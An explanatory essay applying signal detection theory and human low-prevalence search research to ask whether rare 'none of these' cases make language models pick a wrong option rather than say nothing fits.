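# How the rarity of questions without a correct answer affects whether AI models say that nothing fits

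## What is decided when a system says that nothing fits?

People miss a larger share of the things they search for, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Developers train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly on questions that have a correct answer, so "none of these" is seldom the right reply. This rarity might likewise make models less likely to say that nothing fits when that is the case.

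*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) describes test items in which the experimenters take an ordinary multiple-choice question, remove the option labelled correct, and list the rest under letters. If they removed Canberra from the choices for "What is the capital of Australia?", leaving A. Sydney, B. Melbourne, and C. Perth, the accurate reply would be that none of the three cities is the capital.

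Models can also call tools, which are outside programs that look something up or carry out an action. In an example from *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), a test of such models, a user wants population figures for Sweden, but the available tools can retrieve them only for Denmark. If the model called one of these tools anyway, it might well get a valid figure for the wrong country.

Both are none-fits cases because no offered option, tool or available answer is correct. The Danish tool is also a near-miss, since it closely resembles what the user needs but is wrong. Picking something anyway is a false answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool in about a fifth of test cases where every tool offered was irrelevant.

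"Nothing fits" is a judgment only about the options or tools offered. Canberra is still the capital of Australia when the options omit it, and a model may be able to give Sweden's population without any tool. The instructions in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* therefore tell the model not to refuse merely because no tool suits, but to answer from the conversation or its own knowledge if it can. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is stricter about tasks that the available tools cannot achieve. The model should admit that it lacks the tools, and completing the task by a workaround does not count as abstaining. In each setting the model has to notice that nothing offered fits, but what it should do next varies.

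### "None of these" and "I don't know"

"None of these is correct" is a claim about the list, whereas "I don't know which is correct" is a report about the speaker. The first is true or false whoever says it, and a system can say it with full confidence. For example, anyone who knows that the capital is Canberra can rule out all three cities. The second leaves open whether the right option is in the list, and it can be honest even when it is. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, make the same distinction in experiments on perception, between a judgment about the world (whether a stimulus appeared on the left or the right) and a judgment about oneself (whether one can endorse the first judgment with high confidence).

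Research on language models often calls both replies abstention, a term that covers any response that declines to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of that research, separates three reasons for declining. The query may have no answer, the model may not be confident enough in its response, or answering may conflict with human values. Any one of these is enough for a system to decline, so the same behaviour can have different causes. The survey also points out that answerability is difficult to capture with a confidence score.

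The difference between "I don't know" and "none of these" matters for any argument from rarity. Whoever writes the test determines how often no option is correct, while how often a model doesn't know the answer depends on the model and should fall as the model improves. A weak model taking a hard test in which every question has a correct option will have many occasions to say "I don't know" but none to say "none of these". The rarity of questions without a correct option therefore bears directly on "none of these" and only loosely on "I don't know".

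In practice, "none of these" and "I don't know" can be hard to tell apart. A model has the clearest grounds for saying "none of these" when it knows the deleted answer. Often, though, the only sign that nothing fits is that no option looks good, which is also how a list looks to someone who doesn't know the subject. A test that gives equal credit for either reply doesn't show whether the model noticed the missing answer or was just unsure.

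### Evidence and criterion

An ordinary multiple-choice question only requires the answerer to compare the options. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe the laboratory version, the forced-choice task, in which exactly one of several stimuli is the signal and the observer presumably picks whichever makes the strongest impression. Only the relative strength of the impressions matters. When "none of these" is a permissible reply, the best option also has to be good enough, so the answerer needs a standard for "good enough". The level of that standard is separate from the answerer's ability to judge the options.

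Signal detection theory is the usual way to separate those two things. According to Wixted's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Signal Detection Theory*, it emerged in the early 1950s, when statistics and the study of perception converged. The theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence for the category to be detected, expressed as a single number. These numbers form one bell curve for cases that belong to the category and another, lower on the scale, for cases that don't, and the two curves overlap. The observer reports the category whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

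Let "nothing fits" be the category to be detected. The evidence might be how badly the best option matches the question. Four outcomes are then possible:

- A hit is saying that nothing fits when nothing does.
- A miss is a false answer.
- A false alarm is saying that nothing fits when a correct option was available, or a false "none" for short.
- A correct rejection is going on to choose when there is something right to choose. (Choosing the wrong option at that point is a further kind of error, which this analysis leaves aside.)

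Some tests of models already report the miss and false-alarm rates this requires. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), which deletes correct answers from a pool of options, reports them as the "false-answer rate" and the "false-abstention rate", respectively.

Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity and criterion are then

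d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations; at zero the observer cannot tell the categories apart. The criterion, c, is measured from the point midway between the curves. It is positive when the observer demands more evidence than the midpoint before reporting, and negative when the observer demands less. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, an observer reports 93.32% of signals and 30.85% of non-signals. The z values of these rates are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5, which means that the observer discriminates well and leans towards reporting.

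The sign of c depends on which category is called the signal. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to when language models act, and defines a hit as acting when the model should. A model that picks an option too readily would have a negative c under that convention, but a positive c if "nothing fits" is the signal.

Accuracy alone mixes the two quantities. Wixted compares two imaginary people in a test of memory for faces. One correctly accepts 84% of the faces seen earlier and correctly rejects 84% of the new ones. The other accepts 98% of the old faces but rejects only half of the new ones. Their overall scores are 84% and 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both because the second person is just more willing to say "old". Wixted also rightly criticizes tests that present only one of the two categories, since someone who says "yes" to all 25 studied faces gets a perfect score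 even with no memory of them. A test of only none-fits cases has the same flaw. A model that always answers "none" would pass it, and a low score would not show whether the model could tell none-fits cases from the others.

A model that gives false answers may therefore be unable to tell that no option is correct, in which case d′ is low, or it may be able to tell but set too high a bar for saying so, in which case c is high. The distinction affects which remedies work. Stanislaw and Todorov cite an old industrial case in which quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved. The remedies developed from that diagnosis would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults.

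The formulas assume normal curves with equal spread. Where that is wrong, d′ will appear to change when only the criterion has moved. A single set of yes-or-no responses is not enough to test this assumption. The formulas also fail at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. For an observer with no hits and no false alarms, most researchers set d′ to zero. For a model that never says "none", that zero would be a convention, since the model could equally have a criterion beyond any evidence it met.

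Low sensitivity in a model's answers also does not prove that the model lacks the information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six openly available models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal states separated the two groups well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Changing the criterion can't fix this, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the cases. A model that is unable to tell the cases apart in its answers may therefore have no internal information that distinguishes them, or it may have information that its answers don't use.

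### Where the bar should sit

There is a best place for the criterion, and it depends on rarity. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, derives it for an "ideal observer", who knows the odds and the stakes and always takes the response with the higher expected value. Let p be the base rate of the category, meaning the share of all cases that belong to it. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the evidence at hand is if the case belongs to the category than if it doesn't. The ideal observer reports the category when

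likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false report / cost of a miss)

Each cost here is the difference between the wrong response and the right one in the same kind of case. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(likelihood ratio) + ln(p/(1 − p)) > ln(cost of a false report / cost of a miss)

The base rate shifts the log-odds that nothing fits by the same amount in every case, whatever the evidence. A base rate of 50% adds nothing, one of 10% subtracts 2.20, and one of 2% subtracts 3.89. At 2%, if both kinds of error are equally bad, the evidence must favour "nothing fits" by more than 49 to 1 before it is worth saying. Laubrock judges models by the same arithmetic. An observer told that 80% of the texts are by an AI, rather than 20%, should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds that each text is by an AI.

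For the bell curves above, the best criterion works out as

c = [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false report / cost of a miss)] / d′

Suppose d′ is 1.5, a false "none" is penalized as heavily as a false answer, and the observer always picks the right option when one exists and it chooses to answer. The ideal observer then performs as follows.

| Share of none-fits cases | Best c | None-fits cases caught | False "none" rate | Accuracy | Accuracy if always choosing an option |
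|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 50% |
| 10% | 1.46 | 24% | 1.3% | 91.2% | 90% |
| 2% | 2.59 | 3% | 0.04% | 98.02% | 98% |

Sensitivity is the same in all three rows, so the ideal observer goes from catching three-quarters of the none-fits cases to hardly any purely because they have become rare. In 10,000 cases at the lowest base rate, 200 have no correct option. The ideal observer catches six or seven of them and wrongly says "none" about four times, so it gets two or three more responses right than a system that never says "none". If it had kept the neutral criterion, it would have caught 155 of the 200 but wrongly said "none" to about 2,200 answerable questions.

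Better evidence weakens the effect of rarity, because the formula divides by d′. With a d′ of 3, the ideal observer still catches 58% of none-fits cases at a base rate of 2%. A steep fall in detection can therefore result from both the bar and the quality of the evidence. An observer with poor evidence has more reason to rely on the base rate.

The criterion placement described so far is best for accuracy. Maniscalco and colleagues insist that a criterion should only be called optimal *for* something, and a different goal can change the best criterion considerably. Suppose a false answer does ten times as much harm as a false "none", as it easily might for a system choosing among drug doses. At a base rate of 2%, the best c drops from 2.59 to 1.06, and the ideal observer now catches 38% of the none-fits cases. Its accuracy falls to about 95%, below that of a system that always picks something.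 But if each false "none" counts as one unit of harm, its errors in 10,000 cases add up to about 1,590 units, against 2,000 for always picking. If a false answer does 49 times as much harm, this fully offsets the rarity of none-fits cases and c returns to zero. Landy describes airport screeners and radiologists as facing the same conflict, since the rarity of targets favors a high criterion and the harm done by a miss favors a low one.

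An observer may also keep using a criterion in a setting it doesn't suit. Suppose an observer sets its criterion at 2.59 because 2% of cases have no correct option. If it keeps that criterion when half the cases have no correct option, it still catches only 3% of them. Its accuracy is then 52%, when a different criterion could have given 77%. If training on mostly answerable questions affects models in this way, it would do the most harm where questions without a correct answer are more common than they were in training.

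Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, note that healthy observers commonly move their criterion less far from neutral than an ideal observer would. In one experiment they reanalysed, recognising a high tone paid four times as much as recognising a low one. The best criterion was about −0.4, but the healthy group averaged −0.13. A sensible observer would shift somewhat with rarity or reward, so we need to check the size of a shift against the formula before calling it a fault.

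### Which category is rare

Targets are rare in luggage search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that well below 1% of cases in airport baggage checks and cancer screening contain a target. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four per thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America. When a model answers questions, the rare event is that the correct answer is absent, so a comparison with people has to match the model's "nothing fits" to the searcher's "target present".

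| | Rare category | Usual response | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage search | A weapon is present | "Nothing here" | Passing a bag that holds a weapon | Stopping a harmless bag |
| Questions with options | No correct option is present | Picking an option | A false answer | A false "none" |

The ideal-observer rule sets a higher bar for reporting a category when it is rare, whether that category is the presence or the absence of something. Screeners who seldom see a weapon therefore report too few weapons and say "absent" too often. For a model that seldom sees a question with no correct option, the rare category is "nothing fits", so the same rule predicts that it should say "none of these" too rarely, not too often, and pick an option when it shouldn't. As none-fits cases become scarcer, hits (correct "nones") and false "nones" should both fall while d′ stays roughly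 where it was.

That prediction assumes that people miss rare targets because they raise their criterion. If they miss them mostly because they stop searching too soon, since most bags contain no target, the parallel is much weaker, because a model with three cities in its prompt has no search to end early.

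## Why do people miss targets that seldom appear?

Whether we should expect AI models to miss rare targets as people do depends on why people miss them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed volunteers pictures somewhat like X-ray images of luggage and asked whether each one contained a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

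These are percentages of the targets, not of all pictures. In a set of 1,000 pictures, missing 7% of 500 targets means 35 misses, while missing 30% of ten targets means three. People searching for rare targets make fewer misses in total and can be right about almost every picture, but they miss a larger share of the targets they are looking for.

Kunar and colleagues list many other tasks in which researchers have found the effect, including searches for letters, driving hazards, and cancers in mammograms. It even occurs when people look for a horizontal line among vertical ones. Misses seem to become even more common when targets appear less than 1% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which people played a game that involved looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets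 that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The common and rare items were different objects, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

People may miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they adopt a higher criterion, meaning they demand more evidence before reporting a target. The miss rate alone can't show which is happening. Wolfe and colleagues addressed this in 2007 with a simulated baggage search for guns and knives. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) report in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because of a higher criterion. False alarms help to distinguish the two explanations, because both would increase misses but only a higher criterion would also lead people to stop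 fewer harmless bags.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found the second pattern in drivers. Sixteen people watched dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and said whether they had seen a hazard. They learned after each response whether it was correct. When the share of clips with a hazard fell from 50% to 4%, misses rose from 18.2% to 39.7% and false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while d′ went from 2.31 to 2.53, a difference that could be due to chance.

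The drivers shifted their criterion less than an ideal observer would. With a d′ of 2.53, hazards in 4% of clips, and both errors weighted equally, the best criterion is about 1.26, and an observer who used it would miss about half the hazards. The drivers missed 40%, so judged by accuracy alone, they reported rare hazards too readily, if anything. Their miss rate is alarming because on a real road a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually leads to a needless tap on the brake. The feedback in the experiment, however, treated the two errors alike.

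### Two thresholds

A single criterion for the whole picture does not describe how people search it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, propose a model with two thresholds. The searcher attends to one item at a time and reports a target if the evidence for that item meets the first threshold, the decision criterion. Otherwise the searcher moves on to another item, and answers "absent" when the search reaches the second threshold, the quitting threshold.

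Rarity can cause misses in two ways. It raises the decision criterion, so a screener may look at a gun and take it for something harmless. It also lowers the quitting threshold, so the screener may clear the bag before getting to the gun.

To test the model, Wolfe and Van Wert varied how common targets were in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The observers' criterion and the time they took to say "absent" followed the wave, but their sensitivity and the time they took to say "present" did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a model with only one overall criterion could not explain this. They also found that very common targets shift the criterion the opposite way from rare ones.

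*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes a possible process for judging a single item, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "distractor" (a harmless item). In this account, when targets are rare, the accumulation starts nearer the "distractor" boundary, so the searcher needs more evidence to reach "target". This resembles the ideal observer's rule, in which a low base rate subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds before any evidence comes in.

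There is also direct evidence that experience can change people's quitting thresholds. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters tracked people's eyes and secretly inserted a target into the picture partway through a search. When targets appeared after two seconds rather than four, people inspected fewer items before saying "absent" on the trials that had no target. The experiment varied how soon people could find a target, not how often there was one, so it doesn't show how much of the low-prevalence effect comes from quitting early.

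Early quitting and a higher decision criterion should affect error rates differently. Suppose a screener who searches every bag completely catches 90% of weapons and stops 10% of harmless bags, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6. If the screener starts quitting halfway through each search, about half the weapons go unexamined and the hit rate falls to about 45%. False alarms also fall, to about 5%, because the screener inspects fewer harmless items. The calculated criterion rises from 0 to about 0.9, but d′ drops to about 1.5. If the screener had instead reached the same hit rate purely by demanding more evidence, d′ would have stayed at 2.6 and false alarms would have fallen to about 0.4%. A rise in the criterion therefore can't rule out early quitting unless we also check whether d′ stayed the same.

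### Testing the rival explanations

People who have answered "absent" dozens of times in a row might press that key again out of habit, even though they have seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults searched for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, and fruit and vegetables, and half of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next trial. Nobody received feedback, but a notice before each set of 200 trials showed how common targets would be.

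| Share of trials with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The last two columns are for the group that could correct its answers. About 94% of the corrections fixed a miss. Even people who couldn't correct their answers slowed down by an average of 161 milliseconds after missing a rare target, which suggests that they sometimes knew they had missed it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mostly causes errors of action rather than perception, and that it doesn't affect how often people miss targets when they can correct their answers.

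The second of those conclusions is too strong. Misses after correction still rose from 4% to 10%, and although this difference was not significant, a test with ten people in the group could easily have failed to detect a real effect. The task also limited how much a criterion could matter, because a hammer among birds is hard to confuse with anything else. False alarms were below 1% throughout, so most of the remaining errors may have been slips of the finger.

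In later experiments with more ambiguous targets, people still missed rare targets more often even when they could correct their responses. Kosovicheva and colleagues repeated their road-hazard experiment with a new group who could change each response before receiving feedback. These participants missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones, with criteria of 0.90 and 0.24 respectively. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reached a similar conclusion in their 2009 paper, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Habitual key presses probably explain some misses, especially in fast and easy searches, but they can't be the general explanation.

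Early quitting isn't the general explanation either. Fleck and Mitroff found that people responded about 230 milliseconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit, but they acknowledge that miss rates stayed relatively high when Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. The road clips are a better test because each clip ended on its own after a third of a second, so viewers had no long search to cut short. The effect was still large, and d′ did not fall. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects the quitting explanation for searches of moving displays.

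A third possibility is that people look at a rare target and fail to recognise it. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of Perception in the Low-Prevalence Effect*, tracked people's eyes during ordinary searches and also ran "passive" versions that showed pictures in rapid sequence. Observers sometimes failed to report rare targets that they had looked at directly. Failing to reach the target can't explain these misses. A higher decision criterion could, meaning that observers demand more evidence before calling something a target, but so could a loss of perceptual sensitivity to rare things. Distinguishing between these explanations requires false-alarm rates as well as misses.

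The road clips matter most for the comparison with models because they show that the effect doesn't depend on a long search that the observer can abandon. A model choosing among three printed options has no such search.

### How large is the shift?

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues published the most complete synthesis of this research, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search with rare targets (present in 1–30% of trials) to one with moderately common targets (40–60%). They expressed the differences in criterion and sensitivity as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They subtracted the value for rare targets from the value for moderately common ones, so a negative g for the criterion means that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare.

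For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is a very large effect in psychology. If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets is more reluctant to report one than about 96% of people searching for common targets. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, and the interval (−0.11 to 0.37) included zero. The positive sign would mean that sensitivity fell slightly when targets were rare, but this change is tiny compared with the change in criterion. If quitting early had been the main cause of misses, sensitivity should have fallen noticeably.

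The results varied a good deal between studies. Caruso and colleagues estimate that the criterion effect in a new study should lie between −3.50 and −0.10, so almost any new study should find a shift towards caution, but it might be barely detectable. The range for sensitivity is −0.66 to 0.92, so an individual experiment could find a real change in either direction.

Caruso and colleagues then looked for features of the studies that predicted larger shifts. Two did:

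- **Trial-level feedback.** Shifts were larger when people learned after each response whether it was right (b = −0.97, meaning that g was almost a whole unit more negative than in studies with no feedback).
- **The gap in prevalence.** Each additional percentage point between the two conditions made g more negative by about 0.054. A fall from 50% to 2% should therefore produce a shift about 0.43 larger than a fall from 50% to 10%.

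The feedback estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −1.86 to −0.08. Caruso and colleagues fitted 24 such models, enough to produce about one significant result by chance at the usual threshold, but feedback was the main hypothesis they set out to test. A more serious weakness is that studies with and without feedback also differ in other ways, so the experiments that vary feedback directly are better evidence of cause.

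Neither expertise nor time limits made a reliable difference to the shift. The kind of picture didn't either, although too few studies used simple shapes for a reliable comparison. Horowitz's 2017 meta-analysis also traced the effect to the criterion, but it found smaller shifts in baggage searches and larger ones with shapes. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this earlier analysis might be misleading because it described no correction for using several results from the same publication.

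The figure of −1.80 may well be too large. Less precise studies, which are usually small, reported bigger shifts, as would happen if journals rarely published small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely explanation. They also had usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. Neither problem is likely to reverse such a consistent effect, but both are reasons not to rely on its exact size. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials, and few went below 1%, the usual range in real medical and security screening.

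### Why feedback matters

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some participants. By the end, these participants were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who saw a constant share of blue dots didn't change their judgments.

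Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. It persisted even when they warned people that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to keep their idea of blue constant. It also occurred with more complex categories. As threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the milder faces threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

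Rarity made people less willing to report a gun but more willing to report a blue dot. Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference, since Levari's participants had received none. They repeated the dot experiment online, with feedback in one session and none in the other, and analyzed data from 51 people. In each session, blue dots made up half of the first 200 trials and a tenth of the remaining 400. Once blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they received feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more dots blue if they didn't. Sensitivity stayed largely unchanged either way. A second experiment, with shapes from bumpy to rounded, also found a strong low-prevalence effect with feedback, but the opposite drift appeared only in people who did the session without feedback first.

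Lyu and colleagues explain the reversal by suggesting that people know roughly how often they say "blue" but can't count their errors unless someone points them out. Suppose an observer calls 90% of blue dots and 10% of the others "blue". In 200 trials with equal numbers of each, the observer says "blue" 100 times and makes ten misses and ten false alarms. If only 20 of the 200 dots are blue, the same observer, with the same criterion, says "blue" 36 times and makes two misses and 18 false alarms.

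Without feedback, an observer whose "blue" responses fall from 100 to 36 may suspect that their standard has become too strict and relax it, even though the fall reflects a real change in what they are shown. An observer who receives feedback notices that nine in ten of their errors are false alarms, and becomes stricter.

Caruso and colleagues give a slightly different explanation. When targets are rare, by far the most common feedback is that "absent" was right, which may make people more likely to give that answer. The road-hazard experiments provide some evidence for choosing between these explanations, because Kosovicheva and colleagues also tested a group that received no feedback after individual responses and another that received it only after missing a hazard.

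| Feedback after individual responses | Missed at 50% | Missed at 4% | c at 50% | c at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every response | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Missed hazards only | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Without feedback on individual responses, the low-prevalence effect was no longer detectable, even though the experimenters had said that hazards would be relatively rare. The group that heard only about misses could still infer that "no hazard" had been right whenever no message followed. But this group received no correction for false alarms, and its criterion for rare hazards was about half that of the group with full feedback. This result fits the explanation based on errors better than the one based on confirmation, though each group had only 16 people and full feedback also explicitly confirmed correct "no hazard" responses.

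In searches, removing feedback seems to weaken or abolish the shift more often than it reverses it. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells in which people shifted strongly towards caution with feedback and showed no significant shift either way without it. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. With feedback, people missed more Ts when they were rare. Without it, they showed no reliable change in misses but made more false alarms when Ts were rare. These results may differ from those of the dot experiments partly because the boundary between blue and purple is not fixed until an experimenter sets it, whereas what counts as a T is already clear.

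However, people can miss rare targets more often than common ones even without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave their volunteers none, and those who couldn't correct their answers missed 31% of the rare tools but only 10% of the common ones. The volunteers had seen notices saying how rare the tools were, and many of their misses were slips, which a long run of "absent" responses may be enough to cause. Feedback appears to matter mainly for the change in criterion.

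### A learner corrected on every example

Much of a language model's training as an assistant resembles the condition with full feedback. Developers either show the model a question with its correct answer and adjust the model to make that answer more likely, or score the model's own answer and reinforce it if it was right. Based on the human experiments, models should therefore show the low-prevalence effect rather than the drift that Levari and colleagues found. If few training questions lack a correct option, a model should become reluctant to say "none of these".

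The way models are trained leads to the same prediction, without assuming that models resemble people. A common training objective penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the correct answer. A model minimises its average penalty by giving each answer its true probability in light of the evidence, including how common that answer is. If 2% of training questions have no correct option, a model that learned this perfectly would subtract 3.89 from the log-odds of "nothing fits" on every question, as the ideal observer does.

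Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest that the reluctance could outlast the feedback. After a session with feedback in which targets became rare, people tended to remain cautious in the next session, which had no feedback and began with targets common again. Lyu and colleagues think people may have carried over the base rate they had learned. A model that leaves training with a low estimate of how often nothing fits could likewise apply that estimate to different kinds of questions from users. Unlike a person, it may have no later experience to change the estimate, since developers often keep a model's internal settings fixed while people use it.

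The human findings are a poorer guide to how rarity affects a model's sensitivity. People in these experiments already knew what a knife or a road hazard looked like, and Kosovicheva and colleagues gave their participants 40 practice clips, half of them with hazards, before each session. A model may have to learn from its training examples how a question with no correct option differs from a difficult one. If few of those examples lack a correct option, the model might never learn the difference well, and rarity would then lower d′ as well as raise the criterion.

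## What do people do when "none of these" is the rare correct answer?

Unlike volunteers who search for rare guns or road hazards, a model answering questions has to detect when the correct answer, which is usually present, is missing. People do similar tasks when they search pictures that nearly always contain a target, compare travellers with passports that nearly always belong to them, or look for a culprit in a police line-up.

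In all of these tasks, as for models, "nothing fits" is the category to report. A higher criterion therefore means that people need more evidence before they say that the target is absent, that two faces differ, or that the culprit is not in the line-up.

### Searches that nearly always have a target

Wolfe and Van Wert found that observers changed their criterion but not their sensitivity as targets became more or less common. They also ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target. People reported more targets that weren't there than when targets were less common. They were no faster to give the usual answer, "present", but much slower to say "absent". This counts against the idea that people make these errors simply by rushing the more common answer.

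In *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had students search for a letter T among Ls in displays of 24 items, with feedback after every response. The students wrongly reported a T in 0.5% of the displays without one when 10% of all displays had a T, in 6% when half did, and in 23% when 90% did. Their correct "absent" answers took 5.4, 7.0 and 8.7 seconds respectively. Peltier and Becker did not calculate d′ and c, but the students also found more of the Ts when Ts were common, as they would if they had become readier to say "present".

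Many of these false reports were probably guesses. On some trials the display vanished after the student's eyes had come to rest five times, when the student had inspected about three of the 24 items. On these trials, when 90% of displays had a T, students said "present" for 68% of the displays without one. They can hardly have mistaken that many Ls for Ts. Schwark and colleagues found similar behaviour in *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013). Their participants earned a bonus for clicking on the target, but often pressed a "present" button without locating anything, and did so more when targets were common.

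Guessing "present" can be sensible even when a searcher hasn't found a T. Suppose 90 of 100 displays contain a T and the searcher has inspected half of each display. The searcher should have found about 45 of the Ts. Of the other 55 displays, 45 contain a T and ten don't, so "present" is the better guess by more than four to one. Peltier and Becker's benchmark for ideal guessing is too low, because it divides the 45 hidden Ts by all 100 displays instead of by the 55 still in doubt. Their students guessed "present" less often than even this low benchmark. They may have learned something from items they saw only out of the corner of their eye, but they weren't too reluctant to say "absent", given the odds.

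Not every experiment finds the same pattern. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports more misses when targets were rare but no change in false alarms. False alarms were rare, but probably not rare enough to hide a difference entirely, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect. Collins and Schmidt (2026), in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, compared searches with targets in 10% and 90% of displays. People made more false alarms and shifted their criterion when targets were common, but their sensitivity also changed. It rose with prevalence for targets they had memorised beforehand and fell for targets they had only just been shown.

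### Checking a face against a photograph

Someone who compares a traveller with a passport photograph has one option to accept or reject, and that option is almost always right. In an influential 2014 study, Papesh and Goldinger varied how often it was wrong, and the share of mismatches that people missed roughly doubled when mismatches were rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that people missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs showed different people, and nearly 50% when one pair in ten did. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (Davis, Dray and colleagues, 2021) gives the figures as 20% and 45%.

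Face matching is more like a model's task than luggage search is, because both pictures are visible and there is no large display that people might stop searching too soon. Letting people reconsider their answers made little difference, so accidental responses don't explain most of the misses. People might still have looked less carefully. Davis and colleagues note that people responded to mismatched pairs faster when they were wrong than when they were right.

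Later experiments measured sensitivity and criterion separately. In *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) found that rarity changed the criterion but not sensitivity. People who seldom saw mismatches had become reluctant to report them by the second set of 50 pairs. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) gave 91 students 140 pairs each, with mismatches in 20%, 50% or 80% of them. In their first experiment, the criterion again shifted with prevalence while sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. But a finer analysis of the students' ratings, made on a six-point scale, showed that they also discriminated slightly less well when mismatches were rare. Across all three experiments, feedback and larger differences between photographs of the same person made the effect worse by affecting both the criterion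 and discrimination.

Job experience doesn't seem to keep people from missing rare cases. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs.

Rarity alone may not be enough to produce the effect, though. Papesh and colleagues found it only when people received feedback on each trial. According to Caruso and colleagues, Papesh's team attributed this to the feedback teaching people how rare mismatches were. The experiments by Davis and colleagues fit that explanation. In the first, people of ordinary ability judged 50 pairs without any information about how common mismatches were, and they did no worse on the rare kind of pair. In the second, Davis and colleagues told 841 other people the true proportions, and the usual effect appeared. The comparison isn't clean, because the second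 group was better at recognizing faces. Knowing about the rarity isn't always enough either, since the drivers in the road-hazard experiment who knew that hazards would be relatively rare showed no detectable effect without feedback.

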